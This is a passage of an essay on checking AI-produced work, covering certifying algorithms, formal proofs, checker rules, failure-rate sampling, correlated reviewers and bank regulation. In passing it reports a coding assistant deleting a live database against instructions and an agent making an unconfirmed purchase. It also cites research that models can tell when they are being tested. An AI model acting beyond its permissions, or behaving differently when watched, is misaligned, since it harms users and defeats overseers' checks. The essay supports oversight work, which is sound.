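For grids with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of the test take about 60 million. The checker must toss the coins after the AI system's answer is final, and must use exact arithmetic, because rounding can make correct answers look wrong or hide small errors. The coin tosses are needed because someone who only compared row totals would in effect be using v = (1, 1) every time, and would pass the wrong answer above however often they repeated the check.

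If a firm applied this test to every output, it would on average release a wrong product in fewer than one task in a million, even if its AI system were always wrong. The firm would need no pilot or expert labels, whereas Cho and Sun's procedure needed thousands of labels.

The producer of an output can often make it easier to check. In *Certifying Algorithms*, the computer scientist Kurt Mehlhorn advocates certifying programs, which return each answer with a witness, a piece of evidence that lets the user confirm the answer easily. A program that reports that 8,051 is not a prime number could return 83 and 97 as the witness, and the user could multiply them to check. For a total in a report, the witness is the list of amounts that went into it. A reader who added up the two costs in the Western Australian appendix would have found the mistake, whatever had caused it. For a quotation, the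 witness is the page it came from. Some questions, such as whether three universities ought to merge, have no witness that would settle them.

### Machine-checked proofs of software

Formal proofs extend the same approach to much larger outputs. Somebody writes a specification, an exact statement of what the software must do. An AI system then writes a proof, in a language such as Lean or Rocq, that the software meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker tests each logical step. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it does not matter if the AI system hallucinates nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the system try again.

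The checker itself could contain errors. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why mathematicians still trust Lean's checker. The part that judges proofs is small, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the others. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude, as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker on it and expressed full confidence in the proof a day after the announcement.

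Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the method to software in everyday use. In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language account from the news agency РБК-Украина, describes the procedure. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether any crash it. It turned these tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls a library, would not crash under stated conditions. The Rocq proof checker confirmed the proofs.

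A proof covers every input that the specification allows, while fuzz tests can try only some inputs. One of the bugs Claude found was in an image decoder and appeared only with about 64 megabytes of data and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary testing had missed such bugs for years. Anyone who relies on one of these proofs doesn't need to know how often Claude writes bad ones, because the checker rejects them.

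These guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions listed in each specification, and they apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux. A pensions library proved never to crash can still calculate the wrong pension, and the proof checker would not detect the error because it only compares the proof with the specification. Claude also wrote the specifications, so a person who wants to rely on the result has to read those instead of the code. *Cyber Defence*, Metz's *New York Times* article on the companies building such tools, adds that even verified software may behave unexpectedly, because its designers cannot foresee everything that people will do with it.

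The software that runs may also differ from the software in the proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a reply. Its developers proved the key properties of its design in Lean, but they do not promise that the research paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check. Even a flawless cryptographic proof would show only which model wrote a reply, and the reply could still be false.

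### Handoff rules for the example report

The example report has 40 references, 12 calculated figures and 3 legal claims. The rules below illustrate how a firm might apply this reasoning to it. No firm has tested them, and the times are invented. The manager and the analyst agree on the rules before the analyst gives the AI system any work.

1. *Sort the claims by consequence and reversibility.* The client might act on a legal claim by stopping payments or signing a contract, and might be unable to undo it. All three legal claims therefore go into the top group, along with the figures and references on which a recommendation depends, which here means 4 figures and 10 references. If one of the others is wrong, the firm can send out a correction.
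2. *Fix the standard beforehand.* The firm writes down what counts as a pass for each kind of claim. A checker who sets the standard after seeing the draft may be tempted to choose one that the draft meets.
3. *Say what evidence must come with each claim.* The analyst attaches it before the handoff, and the checker sends back any claim that arrives without it. The evidence has to come from outside the AI system, which can invent a web address as easily as a book. The analyst also states which parts the system wrote.
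4. *Name a checker who has the skill, access and time.* The firm adds up the time the checks need and compares it with the time the checkers actually have.
5. *Give the checker power to refuse.* A claim that fails does not go out. If the analyst disagrees, the two of them escalate it to a partner, who must write down the reasons for any decision to overrule the checker.
6. *Record what nobody checked.* A list goes to the client with the report. For the 30 references outside the top group, it states that an assistant confirmed that each work exists but that nobody confirmed that it supports the sentence citing it.
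7. *Withhold what stays unresolved.* If the checker cannot confirm a claim in the top group, the firm treats it as it would a false one. It removes the claim and any recommendation that depends on it, or it delivers the report late.

| Kind of claim | Standard | Evidence | Checker | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| All 40 references | The work exists and the details are right | Entry in a library or publisher's catalogue | Assistant | 80 minutes |
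| 10 references behind recommendations | The cited page supports the sentence | Copy of the page with the passage marked | Subject specialist | 150 minutes |
| 12 calculated figures | A fresh calculation gives the same result | Original data and formula | Analyst from another team | 120 minutes |
| 3 legal claims | The quotation is exact, and the ruling still stands and means what the report says | The court's own text with paragraph numbers | Lawyer | 120 minutes |

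The checks take 470 minutes for a draft that the AI system may have produced in minutes. Each legal claim takes 40 minutes to check, so a lawyer with only one hour can check one of the three. Under the last rule, the other two cannot go out until the lawyer has time to check them. Without the rules, the manager would probably have sent them out with the rest, and the client could not have told which claim the lawyer had read.

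Several of these rules would have applied to the Deloitte reports. The third would have given the lawyer the court's own text of *Amato*. An analyst from another team would have had to redo the Western Australian sum, even if nobody had thought of addition errors as typical of AI-aided reports. The rules are weaker against omissions, because all 55 items could pass even if the report left out a later ruling that undermines its advice. The firm could ask the lawyer to search for contrary rulings, but it cannot specify in advance everything a good lawyer would look for. The rules also assume that checkers catch most of the errors in front of them, which people and AI reviewers often fail to do.

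Two recent proposals deal with the evidence and the record in more detail. One, *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026), describes a format that links each claim in an AI output to a particular version of its source. The format separates several properties that a footnote tends not to distinguish. A source can exist without supporting the sentence that cites it, and a complete, untampered record can describe a wrong answer. When the system cannot measure something, such as how well the evidence supports its confidence, it must record the gap and the reason, not a zero or a default score. The sixth rule above requires the same of people. Ozturk and Aydiner have not yet run their planned test of whether human reviewers find that the evidence supports the claims.

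*Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper on making AI's unstated reasoning open to inspection, proposes a reusable record. The record sets out the claims, the evidence for them, the limits within which they hold, and who has validated which parts. In the paper's example, an engineer checks the reasoning behind an AI system's advice on software design, and later users can see that it passed. This could reduce the work of checking over time, provided that later users look at the limits as well as the approval. For example, a lawyer's approval of a ruling in July might no longer hold in December if a higher court has overturned the ruling.

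### Published frameworks

Bara's framework is the closest published counterpart to these rules. It requires a team to name a human owner before giving a task to an AI system, to budget time for checking, and to change the plan if there isn't enough time. It is stricter than the illustration about legal claims, because a team may not use AI at all for a task if an error could do serious legal, financial or safety harm and the system is unproven at that task. For less serious tasks, an unproven system may only assist a person who does the work. The framework is more lenient at the end of the process, where a team can finish an item with a known deficiency by documenting it as an accepted risk. In the illustration, a claim in the top group with a known deficiency would be withheld.

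The framework also uses failure rates to relax the rules and to tighten them again. An AI system can be promoted to work more independently after several rounds of satisfactory results, with no critical errors and a failure rate below a set limit. Bara suggests three rounds for the first promotion, five for the second and eight for the third. Any team member can reverse a promotion without asking for approval. A critical error reverses it immediately, as does a failure rate above the limit for two rounds in a row. A team that has reached the stage of checking only a sample of outputs but has no past data starts by checking 20%. Bara calls the thresholds reasoned estimates and has not tried the framework in a real organisation. The paper demonstrates the framework with an invented software team, so it offers a detailed design but no evidence that following it would reduce errors.

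*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, is about permission to use an AI system for a given purpose, such as assessing loan applications. It argues that societies let surgeons operate without understanding the brain processes behind their decisions, because examinations, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence make that reasonable. It would have organisations report whether six safeguards are in place:

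- a defined area of use that covers the real work
- some way of checking the outputs
- monitoring for failures after release
- a named actor who is responsible
- a way for affected people to get reasons and appeal
- triggers for restricting or withdrawing the system, fixed in advance

Each safeguard scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 if it is not. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so one missing safeguard is enough to withhold permission, and excellent test results cannot make up for the lack of an appeal. Under this rule, as under maximin, strengths cannot offset a serious weakness, although the rule compares safeguards rather than outcomes. The analogy with surgeons only partly supports rule-based checking, because hospitals also track how often operations go wrong. The paper also requires a way to appeal, which the example rules lack. Those rules protect the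 client, but people affected by the client's decisions, such as the benefit recipients in the Deloitte case, would have no way to challenge a false claim in the report.

### How small firms check AI work

Some workers had arrived at similar rules before these frameworks appeared. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. They use "release work" to mean the checking and sourcing that workers do before an AI-assisted draft goes to a client. The study came out in October 2026, but the interviews took place between July and October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and some participants were using a version with no information after 2021.

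The workers decided what to check largely by whether they would have to defend it to someone outside the firm. At a Kenyan law firm, a partner told staff to treat AI output as a starting point and consult the statutes and government reports. The firm's librarian checked with the official Gazette and the government printers to see whether Parliament had changed the law. This satisfies the fourth rule in the illustration because the firm had named someone with the skill and access to do the check. A sales manager found that links in AI answers kept leading to missing pages, even when the answers seemed correct, and had to find real sources to support them.

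Participants also refused to leave some decisions to AI. A manager at a printing and design company would use AI to analyse data but never to make financial decisions. The head of an outdoor recreation company barred staff from copying AI text into the firm's documents until someone had checked the facts. Others avoided AI for statistics and used search engines and industry websites instead, a cruder version of Bara's ban on unproven systems for high-stakes tasks.

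Abdulhamid and colleagues recruited only people who already used AI at work at least three times a week, and relied mainly on participants' own accounts. Their study therefore shows that small firms can run such checks without a compliance department, but it does not measure how many errors the checks caught. In one case that the rules would have stopped, a partner in a supplies business used AI to help write a proposal in a field where the partner had no deep experience, and was pleased with the result. A trainer in the power industry warned against using AI this way, because people who work outside their own field cannot tell when it is wrong.

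## Whether the failure rate can be known well enough

Supporters of fixed rules claim that organisations have no failure rate they can trust. Supporters of measurement reply that organisations could usually get one by checking a sample of outputs. The sample will be a good guide to later work if the tasks and the AI system stay much the same, checkers can recognise failures, and there are enough outputs to reveal the failures that matter. When these conditions don't hold, an organisation can fix some of them easily but can do very little about others.

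### A change in the mix of tasks

Suppose that an AI system fails on 1% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If easy tasks make up 90% of the work, its overall failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

If they make up half of the work, the rate is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%.

The failure rate more than triples, although the system is no worse at either kind of task. An organisation could cause this itself, since staff who see the system do well on easy work may start giving it harder work. If the organisation tolerated a failure rate of up to 5%, the system would be acceptable only while hard tasks made up less than about 21% of the total.

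A small test can miss the problem. A random sample of 59 outputs from the first mix would contain about six hard tasks, and there is an 18% chance that all 59 outputs would be correct. If they were, the organisation would conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 5%, which would be true until the mix changed. Cho and Sun's guarantee would also stop applying then, because it assumes that later tasks come from the same mix as the pilot.

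An organisation can estimate a separate failure rate for each kind of task. When the mix of tasks changes, it then only has to recalculate the overall rate using each kind's new share of the total. It must be able to sort tasks before it sees the outputs, and it needs a fresh sample for any new kind of task.

### A change in the model

Model updates are harder to deal with, because they can change the rate for every kind of task at once. Suppose the consulting firm in the example writes 20 reports a month, each with three legal claims. It needs 239 correct claims in a row before it can stop checking them, which takes four months. If its vendor replaces the model every three months, the firm will always have to start again before it finishes.

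The firm could keep using one version for as long as the vendor allows, or run the old and new versions side by side on the same tasks before switching. Either way, it has to know when the model changes. The law firm Steptoe, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), suggests that banks pay particular attention to whether vendors must notify them of material changes in what an AI product does.

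### Rare failures

The calculation that gave 59 correct outputs for a limit of 5% gives far more for a limit of 1 in 10,000, again at 95% confidence:

0.9999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 29,956.

That is about 30,000 independent outputs, all checked and found correct. At ten minutes each, the checks would take one person nearly three years of full-time work. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,400 outputs. At 60 legal claims a month, the consulting firm would need more than 41 years to collect even 30,000.

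Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Software on which lives depend, such as an aircraft's flight controls, may need a failure rate as low as one in a billion per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that no known method could confirm such a rate. Direct testing would take far too long, and so would extrapolating from the bugs that engineers had found and fixed. Engineers could instead run several separately written programs and count on them not to fail together, but showing that the programs fail independently would take just as much testing.

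According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a system that has run for n hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing, if nothing else is known about it. Showing by tests alone that it fails less than once in a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

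Most office work doesn't need rates like these. Butler and Finelli's argument matters little to a firm that wants to know whether 1% of its references are false, but much more to a bank that lets an AI system move money, if one wrong payment in 100,000 could be ruinous. Bloomfield and Rushby think testing alone is adequate only for everyday risks. They warn that even to establish a failure rate of one in a thousand, testers must reproduce the real working conditions, choose tests at random from the real mix of demands, and judge every result correctly.

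### Failures that records and tests miss

Incident reports seem to take less effort to gather than other evidence, but they give no failure rate without a count of uses, as Pan and colleagues warned. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database against instructions, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Thirty incidents would mean a rate of 0.3% if people had used a system 10,000 times, and 0.003% if they had used it a million times.

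Even an exact count of uses would leave the number of failures uncertain. If users notice and report only one failure in ten, the thirty incidents represent 300 failures. The proportion reported may also change, such as when press coverage makes people look harder, so a rise in reported incidents doesn't necessarily mean the system has got worse. An organisation can use the reports to decide what to look for in a sample, but it still needs the sample to estimate the failure rate.

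The sample may mislead if the AI system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Ordinary software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did this by detecting laboratory emissions tests and reducing pollution only while they lasted. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test material from real use much better than chance, although not as well as people could. This doesn't show that the models behaved any worse in real use, but it does make a low failure rate in an obvious test weaker evidence than it appears. A larger test of the same kind would have the same bias.

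An organisation can largely avoid this bias in reports and other everyday outputs by sampling finished work, because the AI system then has no information about whether anyone will check an output while it is producing it. Sampling works less well for behaviour that appears only in unusual situations, because a random sample of ordinary work may include none of them.

### Rabanser and colleagues' tests of AI agents

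Rabanser and colleagues studied AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 tasks from GAIA that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second was from τ-bench, where the agent acts as an airline customer-service worker who may issue refunds or change bookings.

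They used twelve measures in four groups:

| Property | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How well the agent keeps succeeding when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
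| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations could do |

Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent on every task five times. Where the developers allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's word choice. They also gave the agents five rewordings of each task and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

The score for consistency of results is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs on a task that succeeded. Suppose two agents each fail 40% of the time. One always fails on the same 40% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, so it scores 1. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so in the long run it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. A manager could learn to keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but would have to check everything the second one did.

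Rabanser and colleagues measured overall reliability as the average of scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. It improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when requests were reworded. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, however, some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures. A firm that releases outputs above a confidence cut-off relies on that ability, so it shouldn't reuse one model's cut-off for the next.

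These results limit how a firm can use a failure rate more than its ability to find one. With a large enough sample, a firm can find even an erratic agent's average failure rate, but it can't tell from that average which outputs to check.

The study also shows that a flawed test can give the wrong failure rate. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the marking scheme. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 sound tasks, every agent's accuracy rose significantly. Even if an agent passed all 26, however, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about 11%. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one software setup for each set of tasks and relied on an AI model to judge whether agents broke rules.

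The newest models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They broke far fewer rules than older models, and most coped modestly better with reworded requests. All three companies have since released more capable models, which may also be more reliable. The small gains of the previous two years are a reason to test for that rather than assume it.

### Why the classical definition is hard to apply

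In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't transfer directly to AI agents, because three of its assumptions don't hold for them.

Engineers first need to agree on what counts as a failure. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or produce something that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated rule. They also need to know what demands the system will face and how often it will face each one. An agent may come across web pages, tools and instructions that its designers didn't list, so there is no fixed mix of tasks to average over. Finally, they need to know the conditions under which the failure probability holds, which for an agent shift as the surrounding software, data and users change.

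Despite their objection, Rabanser and colleagues want measurement and theory to develop together, as they did in software engineering, where engineers counted defects before they had a formal theory of reliability. The objection is strongest for an agent with broad powers and open-ended instructions. It is weak for the references in a consultant's report, because the firm can define a failure as a citation of a work that doesn't exist, knows roughly how many references it publishes, and can record which model and prompt produced them.

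### Conservative Bayesian inference

The sample sizes above assume that the organisation knows nothing about its AI system before it starts. It usually knows something, and it can use that knowledge through Bayesian inference. It assigns a prior probability to each possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as it checks outputs. However, few people can honestly give a probability for every possible rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) develops a cautious version in which assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, consider every set of prior probabilities that fits those beliefs, and use the one that gives the worst answer.

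Suppose that a firm is 90% sure, from tests on similar work, that its failure rate is at most 1%, and has no view about what the rate is otherwise. It wants to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 5%. In the worst case that fits its belief, the rate is either exactly 1% or only just above 5%, because these are the hardest possibilities to tell apart. After 19 outputs without a failure, the firm's confidence that the rate is at most 5% is

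0.9 × 0.99^19 / (0.9 × 0.99^19 + 0.1 × 0.95^19) ≈ 95.2%.

So the firm needs only 19 clean outputs, whereas a firm without prior knowledge would need 59. The two kinds of confidence differ slightly because the 95.2% is a degree of belief. If the firm had been only 50% sure at the start, it would have needed 72 clean outputs.

The method helps much less with the tighter limit. However many clean outputs the firm collects, it can never become more than 90% sure that the rate is at most 1%, because the rate might be slightly above 1% and no sample could show the difference. Salako and Muhammad make the general point that a prior can be the most cautious choice for one claim but not for another, so the firm has to repeat the analysis for each new claim.

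Bloomfield and Rushby explain how engineers use the method for aircraft. If assessors have examined a system's design closely enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults, and the system then runs for n hours of testing without a failure, the probability that it will run for another 10n hours without one is at least about 96%. Nearly all of that comes from the examination of the design, because the assessors were already 95% confident before the tests began.

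Tests also don't have to show at the outset that the system will be reliable for its whole life. If the first year of service will involve 100,000 hours of use, 10,000 hours of tests are enough to start, and experience from the first year then supports use in the second. An organisation could extend its use of an AI system in the same way. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has criticised this approach where it relies on tests and accumulated experience alone. He also points out that early users bear more of the risk, a point Bloomfield and Rushby accept.

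Koopman's criticism is serious for AI systems. Bloomfield and Rushby believe that nobody yet understands how machine-learning systems work internally well enough to justify strong confidence in their design. A firm must therefore base its prior belief on earlier tests, which may no longer apply. The calculations also treat each output as an independent trial, but AI failures often share a cause. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result.

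### Learning from checks and monitoring

An organisation that follows fixed checking rules collects evidence about failures as it works. It can estimate a failure rate from this evidence if it accounts for how it chose which outputs to check. Suppose it produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are hard and 900 are easy. Its rules require it to check all the hard ones, and it also checks a random 90 of the easy ones. It finds 20 failures among the hard outputs and 1 among the 90 easy ones it checked.

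Of the 190 outputs the organisation checked, 21 failed, or 11%. But it checked only a tenth of the easy outputs, so it should count the one easy failure ten times. That gives an estimate of 30 failures among all 1,000 outputs, or 3%. If it had checked no easy outputs, it would have had no basis for estimating how often they fail. An organisation with fixed rules therefore has good reason to also check a small random sample of the outputs its rules leave unchecked.

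An organisation that keeps sampling can also notice when the rate changes. Suppose it checks a random 20 of every week's 1,000 outputs and investigates whenever it finds three or more failures. At a failure rate of 2.9%, chance alone would prompt an investigation about once a year. If the mix of tasks shifted and the rate rose to 10.5%, the organisation would notice after about three weeks on average. By then it would have released about 300 faulty outputs, some 200 more than at the old rate. Monitoring limits how long a problem lasts, so it suits work where the organisation can correct mistakes afterwards. It is nearly useless for rare failures. If one output in 10,000 failed, a weekly sample of 20 would include a failure about once in ten years.

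Airlines learn more from each rare failure because they report and investigate every incident, including minor ones that might be early signs of a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. An organisation can improve an AI system this way without knowing its failure rate.

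### The errors that two reviewers both miss

Every estimate so far counts an output as correct if the checker finds nothing wrong with it. If two people review the same work separately, the overlap between their findings gives some idea of how much both have missed. Suppose that one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Together they have found

20 + 15 − 10 = 25

different errors. The second reviewer caught 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests that the second catches about half of all errors. If the second reviewer's 15 errors are half of the total, there are 30, so the two have probably missed 5. The general formula multiplies the two reviewers' totals and divides by the overlap:

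20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate is sensitive to small numbers. If only 8 of the errors had been the same, it would have been 37 or 38, with 10 or 11 missed.

The formula also assumes that an error one reviewer has missed is no harder for the other to find. Suppose the reviewers are checking legal claims, and both compare quotations with the court's text but neither looks for later rulings. The quotations contain 30 errors. The first reviewer catches two thirds of them and the second catches half, so on average they will find 20 and 15, with 10 in common. If the work also contains 20 claims that later rulings have overturned, the true total is 50 and the reviewers have missed 25. The formula still gives 30, because the overturned claims don't affect any of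 the three counts.

The estimate is too low even if the shared blind spot is only partial. When both reviewers find the same errors easy and the same errors hard, their findings overlap more than those of independent reviewers would, and dividing by this larger overlap gives too small a total. An organisation whose two reviewers share training, sources and habits should therefore treat the result as a minimum. The estimate can be too high when the reviewers have different specialities. A lawyer and an accountant, for example, may find few errors in common simply because they look for different things.

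### US bank regulators

Banks have long experience of measuring how well their models work, so it matters how their regulators treat generative AI. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their main guidance on model risk management, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) describes how banks generally validate a model before first using it, compare its outputs with what later happens, and keep monitoring it. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI agents of the kind that Rabanser and colleagues tested).

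The only reason they gave for the exclusion was that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They didn't say that the failure rates were impossible to measure, so the exclusion is weak support for that view. But it leaves banks without an agreed official method for measuring them. Some insurers have been similarly wary and excluded AI-related losses from their policies.

Under the same footnote, banks should still use their own risk management and governance practices to guide the controls on any tool that the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It isn't binding, but regulators can act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or follow unsafe or unsound practices. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks must confront the risks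 even though regulators consider definitive guidance impractical at the current speed of progress.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued on the same day, announced that the three agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still only a plan in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Meanwhile, examiners were asking banks where they used AI in higher-risk work such as lending, and whether they had a "kill switch". Steptoe's account of 16 November describes the regulatory background but doesn't mention a joint request. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' information technology, in a notice that mentions agentic AI and frontier models, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling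 changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. This request is narrower than the one the agencies promised in April.

On 4 November, the OCC also gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which imposes no new requirements on banks. The OCC (2026) suggests that the strength of a bank's controls could depend on the consequences of a failure rather than the technology's sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. This is close to the reasoning behind fixed checking rules, since an examiner can judge the consequences without knowing the failure rate. But the framework also covers testing and performance monitoring. According to Steptoe, it warns that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or if updates and new prompts change its behaviour.

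### Where a rate can be had

An organisation can get a useful failure rate for work that it does often, that changes slowly in form, and that someone can check with reasonable effort. References fit well. The consulting firm publishes 800 a month across 20 reports. To stop checking whether the cited works exist, it would have to show that fewer than about 0.4% do not, which takes roughly 710 references in a row to works that exist. It could check that many within a month, before the model was likely to change. Calculated figures are nearly as suitable, since the firm produces 240 a month and can check most of them by recalculating.

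Legal claims are a borderline case. A lawyer can judge them, but the firm produces only 60 a month and may never finish a test before the next update. A handful of early failures could still show that the rate is high, but the firm would have more trouble proving that it is low enough to stop checking. Firms that use the same system for similar legal work might manage this by pooling their results, if they agreed on what counts as a failure.

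Sampling can't provide a usable rate for failures that are both very rare and ruinous. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding an AI system with simpler safeguards that engineers can test and understand, so that overall safety depends less on the AI. For example, a bank could use an ordinary program to block any payment above a fixed limit. An organisation also can't get a single failure rate for an agent with open-ended instructions, although it may be able to measure errors in particular steps, such as how often the agent refunds the wrong amount. And it can't count failures that its checkers don't recognise, such as when the AI leaves out a ruling that the lawyer checking its work has never heard of.

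## Whether a second check catches what the first missed

An organisation that does not trust its failure rate can add a second check. If two independent checks each miss 14% of errors, about 2% of errors (14% of 14%) will get past both. A check is independent if its chance of missing an error does not depend on whether the producer or another checker missed it. Second checks are often not independent, because the checkers share blind spots, as the two reviewers in the previous section did, or because the second checker knows what the first concluded.

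### Errors that are hard for everybody

Engineers in the 1980s hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs, and their mathematics also applies to checkers.

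Let θ be the chance that a checker from a certain group, such as a firm's junior lawyers, misses a given kind of error. If two of these lawyers work separately, the chance that both miss it is θ². Averaged over all errors, this is E[θ²], whereas the manager's calculation squares the average and gives (E[θ])². The difference between the two is the variance of θ, so

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Two checkers from the same group cannot be expected to do better than independence predicts, because a variance cannot be negative. They match that prediction only if every kind of error is equally hard to spot.

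Suppose that checkers miss 90% of errors only 5% of the time, and miss the other 10% of errors 95% of the time. On average each checker misses

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14%.

Independence would predict that both miss 0.14², or 1.96%. The true figure is

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 9.25%.

If the first checker has missed an error, the second has a 66% chance of missing it too. A third similar checker would reduce the share of errors that everyone misses only to 8.6%, and the firm would need 32 of them to get below 1.96%. The program checkers described earlier avoid this problem, because each round of new coin tosses catches any wrong product at least half the time.

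A checker with different strengths can do much better. Suppose that the second checker misses only 5% of the errors that usually defeat the first, but 15% of the others. This checker also misses 14% on average, yet the two together miss

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 1.15%.

Two checkers can miss the same error less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to such cases in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), replacing the variance with a covariance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that the result depends on the sign of the covariance, which is negative when the errors that are hard for one checker tend to be easy for the other.

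Whether a second check is worth paying for can depend on the type of checker. Suppose 10% of legal claims are false, each false claim that gets through costs $10,000, and a second check costs $100.

| Second checker | Share of errors both miss | Average loss the second check prevents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent of the first | 1.96% | $120.40 |
| Similar to the first | 9.25% | $47.50 |
| Strong where the first is weak | 1.15% | $128.50 |

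A manager who assumed that two similar lawyers miss errors independently would pay $100 for the second and get back less than $50. If the first lawyer has compared the quotations, a second who searches for later rulings would probably be worth the money.

### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests.

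If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such tests, including two on which eight programs failed. Students at both universities had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that this is also true at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tried only one small problem, and that voting might still be useful even if it helped less than it would if failures were independent.

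AI coding agents show much the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of them produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the next million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

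Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, more than half of the single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two better programs can outvote it. Voting helped less against mistakes the programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

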